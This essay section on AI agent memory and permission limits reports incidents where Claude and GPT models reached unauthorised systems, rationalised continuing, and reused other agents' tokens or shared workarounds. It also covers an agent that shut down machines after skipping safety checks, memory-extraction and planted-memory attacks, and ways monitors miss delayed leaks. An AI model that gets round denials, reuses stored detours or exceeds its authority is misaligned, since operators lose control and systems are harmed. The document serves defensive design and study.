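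An agent can also overreach because it is mistaken about the system's layout. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude ‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, one model recognised a real company's name, concluded that the target was out of scope and changed course. Another stopped only after researchers told it clearly that it had no authorisation.

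Anthropic calls part of the problem "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence selectively so that it can keep working. This falls between an honest mistake and a knowing violation, because the agent believes it is allowed to continue but reached that belief because it was trying to finish the task. When Anthropic replicated one of the scenarios, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82 per cent to about 31–33 per cent in two newer models.

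### Does memory make this worse?

Suppose the maintenance agent gets around a denial once and the job succeeds. Many memory systems save successful procedures, so they would save this workaround. The next time, the agent starts with the copying tool and never triggers the refusal that might have made it reconsider. A monitor that looks for refused calls won't detect the workaround either.

Existing designs could plausibly store such a detour. *Sentry* (2026) gives a struggling agent "insights from previous successful recoveries". Its verifier treats a failure as resolved once the agent stops the faulty behaviour and resumes valid, relevant progress. Copying the file with another tool could pass this check, unless "valid" includes authorised. *ExpGuard* (2026) assesses stored experience before an agent reuses it, but for the risks of attack and task failure. A successful detour with no attacker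 involved might be rated low-risk on both counts. Agents also tend to copy the procedures they retrieve, as the Skill Imitation Trap showed.

Remembering a detour could make an agent overreach far more often. Suppose the agent has a 3 per cent chance of finding the detour on any night, and would repeat a stored one on 90 per cent of nights. Without memory, it overreaches 0.9 times in 30 nights on average. With memory, it takes about 20 nights on average to either find the detour or reach the end of the month without finding it. Those nights include an average of 0.6 overreaches and the remaining 10 include 9, for a total of about 9.6. The 90 per cent is a guess, but the roughly tenfold increase doesn't require the agent to be any worse at recognising rules on a fresh night.

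The AISI incident was similar in some ways. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and other agents found and used them. The messages worked as a crude shared memory through which agents passed on a way around the limits. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens from another agent to try to recover accounts.

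A counterargument is that disposition and enforcement matter more than knowledge, and a good deal of evidence supports it. In Siren, models facing the same kinds of gaps had rates of misaligned use ranging from 0.6 to 25.8 per cent. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), after coding agents had collected enough evidence that they had hit a limit, four models carried on for a median of 66 to 74 steps, while the others took 7 to 21. That study measured wasted effort, not overreach, but it shows how differently models can act on the same knowledge. Enforcement matters because a detour stored in memory is useless if the host blocks its effect.

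The arithmetic also supports the reply. If the agent would follow a stored detour on only 3 per cent of nights, because it recognises what the rule is for, memory adds nothing and the total goes back to 0.9. Knowing the intended boundary also tends to reduce overreach, as the effect of stating Siren's rules shows, whereas knowing the enforced boundary tends to increase it. An agent that remembered why it was refused might well overreach less than one with no memory.

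So the reply is mostly right about whether an agent overreaches in the first place, but less convincing about how often it does so again, especially where the defence is imperfect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that training and prompts shape only what a model tends to do, while enforced limits on its environment bound what it can do. It estimates that the automatic check in Claude Code catches about 83 per cent of overeager actions. If the check judged each action independently, an agent that made four different attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. An agent that remembered which attempt worked could reuse it the next night, while one without memory would have to find a way through by chance again.

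The host's record of denied effects also expires too soon. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, it lasted for one session, whereas the maintenance agent's notes last for months. The agent could still use a detour from May in June, when a host that had cleared its record would treat the copy as a new request. To prevent this, the host would have to keep each denied effect on record for at least as long as the agent keeps its procedures, and drop it when an administrator changes the policy.

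## How the records leak or are falsified, and how to protect them

A host that keeps records of denied effects for months can stop an agent from reusing an old workaround. But those records also show what the company protects, and the agent's own notes contain much of the same information. An outsider could use either the records or the notes, even if they contain no passwords.

### What an outsider gains

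Suppose somebody copies the maintenance agent's memory at the end of a month. They can learn from it that a payroll archive exists but svc-maint cannot list it, that backup-02 connects to the reporting service, and that customer data may not go to test-03. Reading the copy causes no failed logins on those servers. Without it, an intruder would have to learn these facts by trial and error, which can set off alerts, as some attempts did in AISI's test of its own platform.

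Denials may be the most useful entries to an intruder, because people tend to restrict what they value. They also stay useful longer than a stolen password, which an administrator can replace in minutes. Moving the payroll archive or redesigning the network could take months.

Secrets can end up in memory too. In August 2026, Microsoft described problems from a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates incidents in cloud systems and can act on them. During one investigation, the agent found a credential in a customer's code. It repeated the credential in its report and also stored it in memory, marked as something it must not use. The credential now existed in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing it.

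An agent can also leak information without an attacker. The same agent, which had no tool for reading images, sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. If the maintenance agent pasted a full error message into a web search, it would also reveal server names.

### Memory extraction through tools

Providers usually protect memories by isolating them, so that one user's requests can never retrieve another user's records. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) shows that isolated records can still leak through tools. Agents often include remembered text in the requests they send to tools, so whoever runs a malicious tool can receive that text and influence what the agent sends next.

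The researchers filled an agent's memory with 200 records, taken from medical consultations or personal conversations. The malicious tool obtained 80.0 per cent of the medical records when users called it as often as the attacker needed, and 47.0 per cent when they called it only 20 times. In another setting, a single call was enough to obtain 76.5 per cent over the user's next 200 routine questions, because the attack had planted an entry in the agent's long-term memory that caused the leak.

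Extraction rose from about 60 per cent when the agent retrieved two records per search to 90.5 per cent when it retrieved six. On two commercial agent platforms, which the researchers loaded with test data, extraction ranged from 29.5 to 67.5 per cent.

An instruction not to send private data reduced extraction from 80.0 to 32.5 per cent, and a second model that screened the tool's responses reduced it to 54.0 per cent. Gao and colleagues conclude that platforms should isolate memory from tools as well as from other users, by classifying records and giving each tool only those it is authorised to receive. This would suit operational records well, since a weather service, for example, never needs a record of which folders the agent was denied access to.

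The study did not cover operational logs, which contain far more repetition than medical records do. Repetition might slow an attacker down, because each search would return more of the same, but it also means that the share of records extracted understates how much information leaks. If three entries mention backup-02 and an attacker obtains 47 per cent of all entries at random, the chance of getting at least one of the three is 1 − 0.53³, or about 85 per cent. AISI had a similar problem when it tried to hide its name from OpenClaw.

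### One agent reading another's memory

An agent's memories can also be open to other agents in the same company. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an AWS toolkit for setting up agents on the AgentCore service. By default, the toolkit gave every agent a role that could read and alter the memories of all other agents in the same AWS account. An agent needed only the other memory's identifier, which the role's other permissions allowed it to find.

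An identifier is a poor substitute for a permission check, because systems write identifiers into settings files, where an agent may come across them during ordinary work and add them to its map of the system's layout.

Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. AWS responded that the default roles "should never be used in a production system", and its documentation now carries a warning, which helps only developers who read it. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* lists the arrangement the toolkit created, broad read and write access to the whole memory store, as a common mistake. Unit 42 demonstrated the problem but reports no case of an attacker exploiting it. An attacker would first have to take control of one agent in the account, but could then read and falsify the other agents' records.

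### Causality laundering

Information from a denial can also leave the company in an ordinary message. Chinaei calls this "causality laundering" and defines it by four conditions:

1. The system denies an action.
2. A later action has a visible effect outside, such as sending an email.
3. No data returned by a successful call connects the two.
4. The later action would have been different if the denial had not happened or the agent had not seen it.

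Many security tools track data flow with a graph of successful calls and their results. A denied call returns no data, so it usually does not appear in the graph. Chinaei's monitor gives each denied call its own node and links it to the next call the agent makes. Because the monitor has no access to the model's reasoning, it treats the denial as something that may have influenced that next call, and refuses any call that such a link leads to.

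Chinaei tested the monitor on three scripted attacks. In one, the agent is denied access to Linux's password file and then sends an email saying that the file exists. In another, a tool reformats a payment request from an untrusted email, which hides where the request came from. The third uses a contact record with a trustworthy name and an attacker's email address. The monitor blocked all three, while a simpler monitor that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed them all.

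Only the password-file attack involves a denial, and it is a weak example. The monitor refused the read because the path matched a forbidden pattern, so the denial was not evidence that the file existed. The email revealed a good guess and, at most, that a rule existed.

Another weakness is that the method links a denial only to the next call. If the monitor applies its rule only to calls that send something out, an agent could do something harmless after the denial and then send its email unhindered. Chinaei acknowledges that the method can miss delayed leaks. Memory makes such delays normal. The graph covers only one session, but the maintenance agent could mention a denial from March in a message it sends in June.

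The rule would also block good behaviour. After being refused access to payroll-archive, the maintenance agent should ask the administrator for help. That message meets all four conditions, since it goes to someone else, contains no returned data and exists only because of the denial. The definition doesn't consider whether the recipient is entitled to know about the denial. A better rule might attach a list of permitted recipients to each denial, store the list with the memory record, and check outgoing messages against it.

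Chinaei expects false alarms but did not measure them, and used no live model in the test. The results show that a graph can represent the influence of a denial, but they don't establish how often agents leak information this way or how much legitimate work the monitor would stop.

### Invented limits and invented permissions

Anyone who can get an agent to read a piece of text may be able to get that text into the agent's memory. Suppose a planted line in a log file says that svc-maint must not contact backup-02 during a migration. If the maintenance agent stores this as a limit, it stops checking the backups. No call fails and no alert appears, so the company may discover the problem only when it needs a backup.

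A planted permission has the opposite effect. If the planted line records the administrator's approval to delete backups older than a week, the agent may delete them. The host can block the deletion if its own rules forbid it, but the agent's account may have broader rights than its job requires.

Checking every call protects against some invented permissions, but it can't catch an invented limit, because an agent that believes in the limit never makes the call. An administrator can catch invented limits by checking that expected work happened. For example, the administrator could require the agent to report each job it skipped and the record that led it to skip that job.

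Even an accurate entry can cause harm. Azure SRE Agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. Instead of stopping, the agent found a similar case in its memory where the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. The memory was presumably accurate, but it was no evidence about the two remaining checks.

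### MemLineage and PerMIT

Two recent systems try to prevent planted text from gaining authority in memory. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records where each entry came from. Each user, agent or tool that writes an entry signs it with a cryptographic key. An append-only log stores a hash of each entry, so nobody can remove one unnoticed.

Signatures alone are not enough, because an agent that summarises a malicious web page signs the summary with its own valid key. MemLineage therefore also keeps a graph of which entries influenced which others. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for the strength of the influence. Each entry has a level from 0, for trusted, to 3, for content from outside. A new entry c takes the worst level among the sources p that influenced it strongly:

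level(c) = max { level(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. If the maintenance agent summarises a forum post that says week-old backups are safe to delete, the summary inherits the post's level of 3. The agent can still use it to answer a question, but the system refuses a deletion that relies on it.

The threshold τ needs to be set carefully, because repeated rewriting can remove the label. In one schedule that Ouyang and Hou tested, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30 per cent weaker than the one before, so the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth, because an entry with no strong sources counts as trusted.

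In a scripted test with three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without protection and in none of 20 with MemLineage. MemLineage failed when an agent saved a note without recording the untrusted source behind it. A stricter setting prevents this by refusing sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded source, but it also blocks a reminder that the user wrote directly.

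*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and trusts only text that a user typed or that has been confirmed. The agent sees a placeholder for anything else in memory. When it needs the real value, a confirmation screen shows the exact text and its source, and a person or another model decides whether to confirm it.

The proof checker Lean has verified two theorems about what this achieves. The first is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user typed or confirmed for that exact tool. The second compares two runs with the same user input, random choices and starting state, but different untrusted text in memory. If the confirmation screens and decisions are the same in both runs, the agent behaves identically. Hidden text can therefore affect the agent only through what the screens display.

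| | MemLineage | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | Any correctly signed entry, with its trust label | Only what the user typed or somebody confirmed |
| When it blocks an action | The action relies on an untrusted source | Nobody typed or confirmed a value for that tool |
| How it fails | It misses a source or underestimates its influence | Somebody confirms a bad value |
| Main cost | Developers must choose a threshold | Somebody must make the confirmations |

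In PerMIT's tests, no attack succeeded when the agent's own model or a small separate model decided what the gate accepted. Even when the gate accepted everything, at most 10 per cent of attacks succeeded, so much of the protection came from hiding the text. The choice of decision-maker had a larger effect on usefulness than on security. With Kimi-K2.5 as the agent, a score for useful memory was 90 when every decision was correct, 89 when Kimi-K2.5 made the decisions itself, and 50 when one of the small models made them.

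MemLineage seems better suited than PerMIT to a permission map. Almost everything the maintenance agent learns about its limits comes from tool results, which PerMIT treats as untrusted until somebody confirms them. The agent would need a confirmation before using the name backup-02 with a sensitive tool. PerMIT's confirmations also have no time limit and aren't tied to a task. If an administrator confirms a backup folder as a target for the deletion tool during one clean-up, the agent can still use that folder with the tool next month.

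Neither system can verify that an entry is true. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in PerMIT concerns an entry's origin and authorisation, not its factual correctness. The note "The move tool fails on test-03" would have a valid history in MemLineage even if it were false, because the agent did derive it from a tool result. It would be more reliable for the host itself to write and sign a record of each denial, with the account, reason and date, and for the agent's notes to refer to that record.

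### What an error message should reveal

A signed denial's usefulness depends on the reason it gives, but a more specific reason can reveal more about the system. A vague message such as "operation failed" reveals little, but Lian and colleagues found that agents respond to unexplained failures much as they do to faults. Agents respect an explicit denial more often, but the message confirms that a rule exists and may reveal what the rule protects. If the agent stores the message, anyone who later reads its memory learns the same.

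A refusal message can help an agent without helping an intruder much, because the two mostly need different facts. An agent needs to know that a rule refused the call, what effect the rule forbids and whom to ask. An intruder is more interested in the names of machines and accounts, or the conditions under which the call would have succeeded. A message could read "Refused by policy: customer data may not go to test servers, by any tool. Ask the data team, reference 4471." This tells the agent what it needs to know and reveals a rule that an intruder could have guessed.

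The conflict is real when the existence of a resource is secret. A plain denial would reveal that the resource exists, while a false "not found" might lead the agent to recreate it. The host could instead return the same message for hidden and missing folders: "This folder does not exist or is not available to your account. Do not recreate it or look for a copy. Ask the administrator." The agent would then know what to do without learning whether the folder exists. Lian and colleagues did not test such a message, so it is uncertain how well agents would follow it.

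Different readers should also get different amounts of detail:

| Detail | Outside caller | The company's agent | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule refused the call | Only if the resource is public knowledge | Yes, unless the resource is secret | Yes |
| The effect that the rule forbids | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whom to ask, and a reference number | A general contact | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for approval | No | Those that a person must meet | Yes |
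| Names of other machines and accounts | No | Those that its task involves | Yes |
| Passwords and keys | No | No | Only in a system built to store them |

The row on conditions requires some judgement. If a refund requires the customer's confirmation, the agent should know this so it can ask for it. If a filter blocks messages that contain a certain pattern, telling the agent the pattern mainly helps it reword the message to get past the filter.

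### Keeping and deleting records

Keeping the reason, date and account with each denial takes little effort and prevents many of the errors that summaries introduce, but it also makes a stolen copy more useful to an attacker. A reasonable compromise is to store the forbidden effect, the date and the reference number in the agent's memory, and leave the full details in the host's log, where the host can check who is asking for them.

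Permissions and denials should expire differently. If administrators change settings often, the agent has to recheck a remembered permission every few days. The record of a temporary approval should expire when the approval does. A remembered denial also goes stale, but the agent must not treat an expired denial as permission. It should ask before trying again.

The best way to keep secrets out of an agent's memory is never to give them to the agent. Microsoft now gives Azure SRE Agent a placeholder instead of a real credential. A program outside the agent's environment swaps in the real credential for a single call to a single destination, so a placeholder left in memory is useless afterwards. Microsoft is also testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them, though it can remove only the secrets it detects. Once a secret has reached memory, somebody should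 replace the secret and delete the entry.

Separating memories by identity limits both leaks and falsification. AWS recommends dividing memory by session, user, customer organisation, agent or group, and using each agent's role to limit which parts it can reach. If the agent asks for the wrong part, the system refuses. Shared areas are acceptable if somebody has designed and authorised them. Microsoft goes further and limits which memories the agent can see or write during a request, based on the role of the person making it. This prevents someone with few rights from planting a note that later influences an administrator's session.

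AWS also suggests computing a code from the text of each sensitive entry and a secret key, storing the code with the entry, and recomputing it whenever the agent reads the entry. A mismatch shows that somebody changed the text after it was written. The check won't catch an entry that was false from the start.

Even with these measures, the host needs to check every use under rules that the agent cannot change. This is the most important protection because it still works when the records are wrong. Azure SRE Agent can currently read freely, needs human approval for every change and cannot delete anything. Microsoft plans to allow low-risk changes after a separate check of the operation, its target and the evidence for it. This would address the case of the virtual machine that was shut down after three of five checks. But such controls are hard to make complete. Microsoft recently found that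 an action it had blocked through one tool was still possible through another channel.

Deleting a record properly is hard because its contents may survive in summaries and shared notes. A graph like MemLineage's could help find these copies, although Ouyang and Hou designed it to track trust. AWS's memory service also keeps outdated records and only marks them as invalid, which preserves the history but leaves it exposed to theft. MemLineage's log might avoid this problem because it holds only a fingerprint of each entry, and a deletion adds a marker that gives the reason. A host could therefore erase the text and still prove that an entry had existed.

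### Who may edit the memory

DeChant proposed four principles for safe episodic memory:

1. People can interpret the memories, either directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users can add and delete memories.
3. Memories are in a format that users can separate from the rest of the system.
4. The agent cannot edit its memories.

The first principle would let an administrator find out whether the maintenance agent had ever accessed payroll-archive, or what was different on the night a job failed. The third makes deletion practical, since nobody can cleanly remove a memory spread throughout a model. But memories that are easy to read and detach are also easy to steal, so both principles depend on good access control.

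DeChant acknowledges that the second and fourth principles conflict, because the second calls for memories that are easy to change and the fourth for memories that the agent can't alter. The fourth is needed because an agent whose reward depends on its remembered performance might find it easier to alter the memory than to perform better. Similarly, an agent that had worked around a denied permission could delete the record of it.

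Taken literally, the fourth principle would rule out self-written notes, because DeChant says an agent should not add to its memories either. That would be a loss, because such notes can improve agents' performance. Jiang and colleagues had communities of up to 90 agents build shared knowledge about telecom support tasks, then gave it to new agents. With knowledge from the largest community, the average score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.65 to 0.80 and that of Kimi-K2.5 from 0.79 to 0.89. GLM-5 barely improved, but it already scored 0.96 without the shared knowledge. Each entry went through a safety check before the agents shared it, so the experiment supports reviewed notes more than unrestricted editing.

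Two separate stores would give each side most of what it wants. The host writes a log of calls, results and denials, which the agent can read but not change. The agent writes its own notes, which cite log entries, and the host gives these notes no weight when deciding whether to allow a call. A bad note can still waste work or lead the agent to attempt a forbidden call, but it can't erase the evidence, and the system can rebuild the notes from the log. Users can delete entries from both stores, and each deletion leaves a marker.

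The log would be the most sensitive record in the system, because it would hold every denial with its full reason. The agent rarely needs more than a few entries at a time, so the host can return only those that match the current task and account, and alert an administrator if the agent asks for hundreds.
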